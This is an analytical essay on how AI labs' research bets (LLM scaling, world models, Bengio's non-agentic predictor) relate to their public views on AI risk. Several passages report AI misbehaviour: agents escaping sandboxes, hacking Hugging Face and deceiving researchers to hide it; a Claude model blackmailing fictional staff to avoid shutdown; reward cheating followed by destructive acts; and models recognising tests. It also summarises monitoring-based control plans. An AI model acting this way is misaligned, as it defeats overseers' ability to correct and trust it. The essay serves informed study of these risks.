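# How a Lab's Research Bet on an Architecture Shapes Its Public Stance on AI Risk

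## The main research bets and what counts as a position on risk

Companies and scientists who want to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which kind of system will get them there and how dangerous it would be. An architectural bet is a commitment of money, staff or reputation to one kind of system as the way to human-level AI. A risk stance is what a laboratory or scientist says publicly about serious harm from AI, including what anyone should do about it. The bet could plausibly shape the stance, since a researcher who considers today's systems a dead end has less reason to fear them.

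Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for deep learning. In this technique, which underlies today's AI, networks of simple connected units learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of the interview, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026). In November CBS News ran the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Of the three, only LeCun is not deeply concerned. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about extinction.

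LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to pursue an alternative to language models. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that is designing an AI system without goals of its own. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, runs no AI company. LeCun's calm about AI risk fits the idea that a research bet drives a researcher's stance, but Hinton is alarmed and has no obvious bet that would explain it.

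### Five routes to human-level AI

Most of the investment goes to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides LLM development into stages. During pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text and other material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program adjusts it to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Answers can be judged by people's preferences or, in mathematics and coding, by an automatic check.

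Reasoning models, which this kind of training helps to produce, write out intermediate steps before answering. The Safety Report illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and stays dry until drowned. A model without the extra steps answers "sugar cube". A reasoning model compares a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues, and answers "coffee beans" as the best fit.

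LLMs are attractive for their breadth, since one network can learn law, chemistry and poetry from the same training. Their backers expect further progress from scaling, which means improving a known kind of model chiefly by giving it more computing power, data and training. The meaning of "scaling" has broadened, though. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from model size alone.

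LeCun holds that text leaves out too much. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports his view that LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. His remedy is a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Planning is then a search in which the system imagines several actions, predicts where each one leads, and chooses the one that ends nearest the goal.

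LeCun's own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes these predictions as abstract summaries. A generative video model has to fill in every pixel, whereas a JEPA can ignore details such as the movement of leaves on a tree, an example from Chatellier (2026), *From language models to world models*. Meta's V-JEPA 2 shows the idea at small scale. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot footage. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, planning towards a picture of the desired result. The developers had collected no data from those robots in those settings, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* Moving objects around a table is a modest skill, but it depends on foresight about physical consequences, which this bet is meant to add.

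Other researchers want an agent to learn chiefly from the results of its own actions. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but they apply it on top of knowledge gathered from human text. In a 2022 paper that Chatellier quotes, LeCun, a critic of relying on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a self-driving system that may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a corner too fast ends badly, whereas a human driver foresees the skid. The example also shows the method's appeal, because the car can learn from driving what nobody has written down. A system that learns this way could in principle discover things that no person knows.

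Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Given a word problem about two trains, the network might turn the sentences into an equation and pass it to an algebra program, which will do the arithmetic correctly. A related approach, program synthesis, searches for a program that fits a few examples. From the pairs 2 and 5, 3 and 7, 4 and 9, it might produce the rule "double the number and add one", which a person can read and which works just as well on five million. Advocates want this exactness and the ability to generalise from very little data. Deep learning's success at tasks that earlier rule-based methods handled poorly is some evidence against their approach.

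Bengio is betting on a system that does not act as an agent, meaning one that does not choose its outputs to bring about a goal. It is roughly comparable to a weather model, which forecasts rain without aiming to cause it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and proposed three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions of other AI agents, and supporting research into safer and more capable AI.

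*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core as a predictor that takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by updating a prior belief on all the data. Most of the data are tagged as something somebody said, and only items such as direct measurements and proven results enter as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they write it, and the best explanation need not be that the Earth is flat.

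Two further features keep goals out of the system. The training process never rewards a prediction for its effects in the world. A separate layer of ordinary code, which the designers can audit, withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set threshold compared with staying silent. The design offers a forecaster with no stake in the outcome, but much of it is still theoretical. The data-tagging step is a list of requirements without a finished algorithm, and the paper's proof that training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare such predictors are.

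### Where the labels blur

Few working systems fit under one label. The Safety Report calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Developers also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead and pursue goals. A product that searches the web, runs a program to check its arithmetic and then tries again uses ideas from the neurosymbolic tradition. Training on automatically checked answers is a form of learning by trial and error. A critic who calls LLMs a dead end and an enthusiast who points to the latest LLM product may therefore be talking about different things.

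Laboratories also bet on more than one approach. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini language models, models for robots, and Genie 2, which simulates video-game worlds. "World model" is a loose term. Chatellier sorts the systems usually discussed as world models into five families but excludes one, video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, because a viewer cannot try a different action and see a different result.

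Bengio's 2025 proposal also contains a world model, but it generates theories for answering questions, whereas LeCun wants his for choosing actions. The term "non-agentic" describes the core of Bengio's design, but perhaps not the eventual product. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his method can reuse most of the LLM toolbox, and that he is now working on an agent built from the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and act on those estimates.

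### The five parts of a risk stance

A risk stance has five parts that can vary separately: how soon the harm might come, how likely it is, how severe it would be, how controllable it is, and what policy follows. Speakers often combine several of these in one claim. One example is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential 2016 paper with Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with catastrophic and irreversible results. His warning covers likelihood, severity and timing, but not whether anyone can prevent the outcome or how.

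A prediction about timing should name the event it predicts. Hinton told the BBC that catastrophe might be ten years away or less. LeCun told an audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. Because one prediction is about a disaster and the other is about progress toward a capability, the gap between ten years and five does not measure how much Hinton and LeCun disagree.

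Estimates of likelihood are even less firm. Hinton said of his 10% estimate that nobody knows how to make a sensible one, although he also called 1% foolish. His number is better read as a conviction that the risk is substantial than as a measurement. The harms debated in public range in severity from leaked user data to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. A probability means little unless the speaker says which harm it refers to.

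Hinton and LeCun have both discussed controllability in relation to a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their makers had asked, that the sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton stressed that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had deceived the human researchers to hide what they did. Both descriptions could be accurate. A badly built sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not the concealment.

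The other four parts of a position on risk do not by themselves determine its policy recommendations. In September Hinton asked for independent evaluators to test models, and wanted regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Two months later Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, placed him in the "slow it down, fast" camp. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could support either recommendation, or stricter ones.

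Dividing people into worried and unworried obscures views like Bengio's. By January 2026, his own research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", according to *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). In May he was warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These statements need not conflict, because he is optimistic that AI can be controlled but alarmed by the stakes and by what companies are building in the meantime. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that current approaches will fail, but that he finds even a 1% chance of something going really badly unacceptable. He also said he is convinced that a technical solution exists and will not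 take a decade. LeCun does not fit neatly among the unworried either, since he said at Brown that agents unable to predict the consequences of their actions "might be dangerous".

### Personal view, official position and conduct

A scientist's beliefs, a laboratory's official position and its actions are separate pieces of evidence, and they can differ. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers speak in measured terms to the press but voice fear in private. This is one departing employee's account of private conversations, and outsiders cannot check it.

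Executives at both companies took a calmer official line. According to Fortune (2026), they have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. By November, after the listing, Kennedy put the company's infrastructure commitments at $1 trillion.

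Anthropic had also called for slower development of the most advanced models, and OpenAI and SpaceX had backed the call. The company argues that it should keep building in case China develops such models first, though spending on that scale while asking for a slowdown looks hypocritical. Hinton told Kennedy that he is glad Anthropic warns of the dangers but does not find the argument about China convincing. Leaders who accept the argument, sound or not, could be sincerely alarmed and still build as fast as they can, so their conduct alone does not show what they believe.

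The three kinds of evidence are harder to separate at AMI Labs and LawZero, because each organisation works on its founder's design and the founder is its best-known voice. Bengio says in *Introducing LawZero* that he launched the organisation in response to evidence of deception, hacking and self-preservation in current models, and to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. If that is right, his view of the risk led him to the research bet.

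## Ways a technical bet and a risk view could be connected

People usually suspect that an AI laboratory's research programme leads it to a convenient opinion about risk, which is the reverse of Bengio's account. Influence in either direction could produce the same pattern, in which people who favour one kind of AI tend to share a view of its dangers.

A lab's technical bet could plausibly be connected to its view of AI risk in five ways. A technical belief may logically imply a view of the risk. A lab may say what serves its interests. People who build one kind of AI may judge all AI by it. People who already hold a view of the risk may choose their research or employer to suit it. Finally, one theory of intelligence may lie behind both the bet and the stance. The explanation matters to anyone weighing a lab's opinion, because an opinion that follows from technical knowledge is better evidence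 about AI than one that follows from the lab's need for funding.

### What a technical belief implies about danger

Take a catastrophe that comes from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. In the simplest version, three things must happen for this to occur by 2035. Somebody builds human-level AI, the system turns out misaligned, and people fail to contain it. The risk is then a product:

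risk by 2035 = P(human-level AI by then) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(not contained, if misaligned)

Because of the "if" clauses, the chance of misalignment here is the chance given that somebody has built the system, however unlikely that is. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

A believer in scaling LLMs might put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 80%, and the chances of misalignment and of failed containment at 30% each, for a combined risk of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7.2%. A sceptic might accept both 30% figures but give human-level AI only a 5% chance by 2035, for a risk of 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45%. The believer's estimate is 16 times the sceptic's, so the believer would sound alarmed in public and the sceptic dismissive, even though they agree about how hard such a system would be to control.

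The sceptic's 5% has to cover human-level AI of every kind, though, so doubts about LLMs justify it only if the sceptic also expects no other design to get there soon. Suppose the sceptic gives LLMs a 5% chance of reaching human-level AI first by 2035 and some other design a 50% chance. If the other design is no easier to control, the risk is 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 5%, which is most of the way back to the believer's figure.

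A founder raising money for a rival to LLMs is badly placed to argue that no alternative to LLMs will arrive. Such a founder might give the new design a 60% chance of succeeding by 2035 and, if it succeeds, a 1% chance of being misaligned. The risk from that design is then 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.18%, one-fortieth of the scaling believer's figure. The difference in schedule explains very little of this gap. With a 30% chance of misalignment, the founder's figure would be 5.4%. So the disagreement is almost entirely about whether the new design can be controlled, and evidence that LLMs plan badly or misunderstand the physical world doesn't help settle that question.

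The founder also has to count the risk from other people's systems. If LLMs have even a 20% chance of arriving first, and the 30% figures apply to them, they add a 1.8% risk, ten times that of the founder's own design. Someone can therefore be confident about one design and still be alarmed about the field, which is roughly Bengio's position.

A sceptic who gives human-level AI a 5% chance by 2035 might give it 80% by 2060. Unless researchers use the extra years to get better at controlling AI, the risk by 2060 is the same 7.2%. Pessimism about LLMs can therefore only justify postponing concern. LeCun's lack of concern about extinction isn't limited to any period, so it must have another basis, presumably a belief that people will be able to control whatever they build.

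The formula also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and accidents with systems well below human level. Someone who considers LLMs a dead end has no logical reason to be calm about either, and might worry more than an enthusiast about companies putting unreliable software in charge of things. In practice, the three probabilities are also not independent. A believer in scaling may think that a more capable system is harder to contain, in which case technical optimism raises two of them.

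If the connection is mainly logical, risk estimates should change when technical premises change. A researcher who becomes convinced that LLMs can reach human level should raise their risk estimate by about as much as the calculation implies. Two researchers who share all the premises should reach similar estimates, even if one owns shares in a lab.

### Promises, warnings and money

A laboratory needs customers, investors, recruits and tolerant legislators, which gives it reasons to say some things and keep quiet about others. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, hold that many scientific ventures depend on promises for momentum, especially before they have a product on the market, when nobody has yet shown their practical value but investment has to continue.

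*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), applies the sociology of expectations to AI. It draws on Harro van Lente's work from 1993 and on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). In this tradition, promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. A laboratory that predicts human-level AI can raise money for chips, train a better model with them, and point to the model as grounds for the next prediction. This loop does not guarantee success, and the Expectations Network, a group of researchers formed in 2002 to study these dynamics, observes that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual results.

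Warnings can attract resources too. *The Compulsory Imaginary* borrows the term "vanguard vision" from Hilgartner and colleagues, who used it in 2015 to describe how the people closest to a technology claim the authority to define which futures are possible, which are desirable and which to avoid. A statement that AI could kill everyone implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful and that the speaker understands it better than most, so it may persuade investors to buy as well as legislators to act.

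*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls existential risk a "wishful worry", an imagined threat that overshadows urgent present problems. It argues that talk of this risk diverts attention and resources and helps justify leaving control of AGI to a few people. In their book on resisting the technology industry's hype, Bender and Hanna likewise treat the question of whether AI will take over the world as part of that hype, and ask who stands to gain.

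A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company steers regulation to its own advantage. For example, a law might require six months of expensive testing before anyone may release a powerful model. A company with a large safety department could afford the testing, but a start-up or a university group that gives its models away might not. The large company might support the law because it fears its own technology or because the law would leave it with fewer competitors, and its testimony could be identical in either case.

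These accusations have some force against companies, but they do not account for everyone who issues the warnings. *Deep Hype* includes Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, among the people whose warnings serve this function, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Deep Hype* also holds that such talk reinforces calls for unregulated progress, which is hard to reconcile with Hinton's requests for outside evaluators and regulation.

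Using alarm as advertising also carries commercial and political risks for a lab. A hospital choosing software may not want a supplier who says that its products' successors could end civilisation, and a legislator who believes the warning may prefer a ban to a licence that incumbents can afford. A warning can also be correct even if it is profitable. Firms that build flood defences gain from fear of floods, but their gain has no effect on how high the river rises. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* likewise doesn't treat marketing as settling the matter. It accepts that some sceptical objections are well founded, but suggests that others may underestimate the evidence that AI will transform society.

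Labs that build LLMs also benefit from sounding calm about risk, because it reassures customers and suggests to governments that there is nothing to regulate. For critics of LLMs, the most useful message depends on the alternative they offer. A start-up with a more capable alternative gains by calling LLMs a dead end, while a non-profit with a safer one gains by calling them dangerous. LeCun and Bengio each stress the flaw that his own design is meant to fix. A sincere scientist who identified a flaw and then designed something to fix it would do the same, so this is not necessarily suspicious.

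Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance offers a precedent: hawks and doves both drew on the same technical doubt. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's observation that people used uncertainty about the missiles' accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and adopting a more dovish defence policy, for radio guidance, and for larger warheads.

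An account that treats both alarm and calm as self-serving therefore predicts nothing. To be testable, it has to specify a particular gain in advance, for instance that a laboratory will sound more frightened before a committee drafting a licensing law than in a sales presentation the same month. Such differences between audiences do occur in other fields. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) draws on interviews with 24 scientists, officials and other users of disease models, and on documents, many of them about Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. One scientific paper reported that a model had in many cases predicted exactly which farms would become infected. A review for the government, which shared an author with that paper and was finished a year later, concluded that results for individual farms were too uncertain to be of much use.

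The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different control measures. A journal article for microbiologists described the same model more modestly, as a way to explore the expected impact of such measures. The difference need not reflect dishonesty, since textbooks, research papers and briefings have different purposes. A laboratory's change of tone between audiences is therefore some evidence of self-interest, but weaker than it first appears.

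### Judging all AI by the kind one builds

People can also be biased without standing to gain anything. The sociologist Wiebe Bijker and others used the term "technological frame" for a social group's shared understanding of a particular device, including local knowledge of how to use it. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) brought the idea into the study of organisations, defining a frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people in an organisation use to understand technology. In one of the paper's examples, engineers consider a database flexible because they know how to change it, while users consider it rigid because they have only ever seen one fixed screen, and each group is right about the database as it encounters it.

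Frames mostly operate unnoticed. Orlikowski and Gash stress that frames are useful because they let people interpret ambiguous events and act without starting from nothing. But frames can also make people distort new information to fit what they already believe. The executives of Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, were so sure their product was superior that they failed to recognise the threat from electronic calculators until the company was close to ruin.

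Something similar could happen in AI. People who train LLMs work with systems whose abilities emerge from training and whose inner workings are hard to read, so they may come to expect any advanced AI to be opaque and surprising. People who write an explicit objective for a planning system may instead come to expect any advanced AI to do what its objective specifies. LeCun saw a badly built test environment in the Hugging Face incident and Hinton saw deception, which would fit this pattern. But they could also have disagreed in this way by reasoning carefully from different premises.

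Orlikowski and Gash based their argument on how people in an organisation received groupware (software for shared work), not on forecasts of catastrophe, so extending it to AI risk is a hypothesis. The Facit case also benefits from hindsight. Its executives seem to have misjudged the technology chiefly because electronic calculators succeeded, and the same stubbornness would have looked like good judgement if those machines had failed.

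How someone answers a hypothetical question is a better sign of a frame than a wrong forecast. One test is to ask a sceptic how dangerous a human-level LLM would be if somebody built one. The sceptic in the worked example would say 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, the same answer as the believer. Someone whose thinking is controlled by a frame is more likely to reject the question or reply with an anecdote about a chatbot's recent mistake.

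Frames also spread socially. Orlikowski and Gash draw on research showing that professional training passes shared assumptions to newcomers and that close colleagues tend to hold the same expectations. If this social spread connects research bets to risk stances, even new recruits with no shares or public role should drift towards their colleagues' views.

### The certainty trough

MacKenzie's missile study suggests another way a person's position could affect their confidence. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) draws on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation technologists, navy and air force officers, and senior defence officials, including former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Nobody could test the missiles under the conditions of nuclear war, so belief in their accuracy always depended partly on inference.

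In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) reports that the people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were often unsure of it, because they knew how they had arrived at it. People committed to the missile programme who relied on others' measurements were more confident. The greatest doubts came from people alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers and made the supposed accuracy of missiles a campaign issue. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it.

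The "certainty trough" is the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from where people produce the knowledge. Uncertainty is fairly high among the producers, lowest among the committed users, and highest among the opponents.

Placing AI engineers at the left of this graph, executives and investors in the dip, and LeCun on the right would be too simple, because the people concerned do not fit neatly into one position. Dario Amodei did safety research himself before founding a company whose staff now produce much of the knowledge he relies on. LeCun produces knowledge about JEPA and opposes LLMs, so he belongs at both ends, depending on the technology. Hinton helped to create deep learning, but he is troubled by how well it works.

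What a person is certain about also matters. In the missile debate, confidence meant believing that the weapon would land near its target. Confidence in LLMs could mean believing that they will reach human level or that people will be able to control them. An executive who is sure that LLMs will reach human level will be alarmed if unsure that people can control them, and cheerful if sure of that too. The trough predicts how firmly people hold their views, but not whether those views are frightening.

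Other researchers have found the curve useful but too simple. Shackley and Wynne (1995), in *Integrating knowledges for climate change*, used it to examine the sometimes tense relationship between climate modellers and researchers who study climate impacts, taking crop models as an example. A post on a reading group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objected that the single horizontal axis cannot separate politics from distance from the laboratory, and that Goldwater's doubts reflected both.

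Myanna Lahsen raised a more damaging problem after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Because many sites contribute to a climate model, she found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the flaws in their own models. The same could easily be true of AI, where one team gathers the data, another trains the model, and millions of customers use it in ways neither team tried. An engineer's doubts deserve attention, but the certainty trough is no reason to assume that the engineer is the best judge.

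### When the risk view comes first

The explanations above assume that the research bet, or the position that comes with it, influences the stance. The influence may also run the other way. People choose where to work and laboratories choose whom to hire, and these choices can create a selection effect, a pattern that exists only because of who ended up where.

Staff at different laboratories can hold different views on AI risk because of who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two laboratories employ 1,000 researchers, half of whom are alarmed about AI risk. 80% of the alarmed researchers join the laboratory with a reputation for caution, and 80% of the others join the second laboratory. A survey would then find that 400 of the 500 employees at the cautious laboratory are alarmed, compared with 100 of 500 at the other, and it would look as though working at the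 cautious laboratory makes people worry. Similarly, when an alarmed employee such as Coxon resigns, the average view of those who remain may become a little calmer.

Selection can then lead into the other routes. A researcher might join a laboratory out of fear, hoping to make its models safer, and five years later have a team, valuable shares and like-minded colleagues. The fear would explain why the researcher joined, but it might not explain what they say now. So a statement made before joining is better evidence of why they joined than a later recollection.

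The bet and the stance may also share a cause, such as a scientist's theory of intelligence, without either causing the other. A scientist who believes that intelligence is chiefly the ability to predict, and that designers install goals as a separate part, would naturally build a system with an explicit objective and regard control as ordinary engineering. Another may believe that any system trained hard enough to succeed will acquire its own goals, whatever its designers wanted, and so would avoid training agents by reward and fear companies that do it. Temperament could also shape both, since an optimistic person may back unproven designs and expect AI to turn out well.

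A general theory of this kind is about intelligence itself, so it covers every design, including those the scientist has no stake in and those nobody has thought of yet. On the logical route, by contrast, a risk view follows from what a particular design can do, so it should vary from one design to the next.

### Telling the routes apart

Most single statements fit several routes. A founder who calls LLMs a harmless dead end may have reasoned it out, may be raising money, or may have believed it since graduate school. Changes are more informative, particularly when only one thing changes, as when a scientist moves to a new employer but keeps the same technical beliefs. Surveys can also help because they include researchers who have no lab to promote. Since several routes can operate in one person, the observations in the table can change how much weight each route deserves but will seldom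 rule one out.

| Route | Observation in its favour | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | A speaker revises a risk estimate after new evidence about what a design can do or how controllable it is, while job and funding stay the same | The speaker's technical premises change and the risk estimate does not |
| Interest | Tone changes with the audience, a pending law or a funding round, in a direction somebody predicted beforehand, while the technical evidence stays the same | The speaker persists with a message that costs money or allies |
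| Habit of thought | The speaker cannot answer "suppose it worked", or attributes to a rival design a trait that only the familiar one has | The speaker describes the rival design accurately and gives it a separate risk estimate |
| Reverse causation and selection | Dated statements show the same risk view before the person chose the design or employer | Recruits arrive with varied views and converge after they join |
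| Common cause | The speaker gives one reason for both the bet and the stance, and applies it to designs in which they have no stake | The speaker abandons the underlying theory but keeps both the bet and the stance |

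## What labs that scale language models say about risk

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all build large language models in broadly the same way, and they agree on some points about risk. Each takes seriously the prospect of AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, possibly within a few years, and says that such AI would bring serious risks. But their shared architecture can't explain why they disagree about what the main danger is, how people can control it, and whether anyone should slow down.

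### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind has explained in unusual detail how its technical bet connects to its safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society, but place a self-driving car crash below it and a permanent catastrophe for humanity above it.

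The plan depends on five assumptions: developers will stay within the current paradigm; AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level; nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible; AI may speed up the research that improves it; and capabilities will not leap suddenly while inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Shah and colleagues define highly capable AI as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

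The assumption about the paradigm is the architectural bet, and the paper considers two ways it could fail. Progress might stall before AI becomes dangerous. Much of Google DeepMind's safety research would then become irrelevant, but the danger would not arise either. Alternatively, a new paradigm might replace the current one. Many of the plans would then no longer be appropriate, and the company would have to rethink its approach. As in the earlier worked example, the failure of LLMs lowers the risk only if no other design takes over.

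The bet also covers more than LLMs. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: more computation and data, learning and search to exploit them, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. Their examples of rival paradigms are computer emulations of human brains and systems that make little use of learning. LeCun's JEPA also learns from large amounts of data, so it arguably falls inside the paradigm he wants to replace.

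Some of the reasons given for the bet are financial. Companies have built data centres for current methods and workers have learned the matching skills, so switching would waste both. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that rising computing costs give investors more reason to look for cheaper methods. Their forecast may well be right, but it is partly about where investment will go. It fits a pattern described in the sociology of expectations, in which spending on a technology becomes a reason to expect more of it.

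On control, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does what they intend, using AI to help people judge its work. In case that training fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues call this a roadmap and not a solution. They say little about policy beyond wanting common standards that would keep competition from eroding safety.

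### From scaling to urgency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons from similar premises to a more alarming conclusion. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, concerns "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Amodei argues that powerful AI may be close, because AI improves predictably as developers invest more in it, and that its behaviour would emerge from training rather than from developers' specifications. It might therefore do enormous harm before anyone has learned to control it.

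The claim about predictable improvement comes from scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's founders were among the first to document. The best-known laws concern a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They have roughly the form

L = kC<sup>−a</sup>

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation in training, and k and a are constants. Suppose that a is 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. The next tenfold increase brings another 11%. Shah and colleagues cite work that found such trends across six orders of magnitude. They also cite estimates that computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms halve the computation required for a given result every eight months, a further factor of 2.8 a year. Together these are worth an elevenfold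 increase in computation every year.

Loss does not directly measure ability, though, and its trend could change. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy, continue at the same rate, or accelerate dramatically. They described capabilities as "jagged" because models answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Shah and colleagues say that overall benchmark performance has also tracked computation fairly well. That answers the objection for average performance, but it is not enough to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

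Whether steady improvement implies short timelines depends on how far one extends the trend. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. He thought progress might even speed up, mainly because AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so helped to build its own successors. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official timeline, and expressed doubt about that timeline. Scepticism is reasonable given the history of such predictions. Shah and colleagues mention a review of 95 predictions about AI, in which the experts' predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

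Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives some outside evidence of acceleration. It reports that the evaluation organisation METR, which examined Anthropic's research from the inside, found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers cannot check much of the basis for this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. But the argument for urgency doesn't depend on a confident date, because a lab needs safeguards it can apply soon if powerful AI has even a moderate chance of arriving within a few years. Google DeepMind concentrates on methods that fit existing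 models for the same reason.

Amodei then turns from speed to control, describing training as closer to growing something than to building it. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line as they would in ordinary software. In one Anthropic experiment, a Claude model facing shutdown sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from the other major developers often did the same. In another, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then behaved destructively in other ways. The destructive behaviour stopped when the instructions permitted the cheating, a fix that few people would have predicted.

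Critics object that some of these experiments are a kind of entrapment, because researchers set up situations that invite bad behaviour. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's production environments. Testing before release is less reassuring because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise a test, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internals so that it treated the situation as real. These results are good evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but they don't show how often a much more capable model would do something catastrophic.

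Amodei rejects the claim that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, and thinks that people who don't build AI put too much trust in neat theories about it. He also rejects a view he attributes to LeCun, that a machine trained to follow instructions has nothing that would give it dangerous impulses, just as a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't. He claims that a few of the strange behaviours that emerge from training will be persistent and destructive, and that they become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

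Amodei argues that many AI systems may not keep each other in check as people do, because people vary enormously, whereas AI systems share training methods and may all derive from a handful of base models. Their failures could therefore coincide.

This argument depends on LLMs only for its claim about how soon powerful AI will arrive, which draws on the scaling laws. Any system that acquires its goals through training could behave in ways its makers didn't expect, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for an architecture different from that of today's LLMs.

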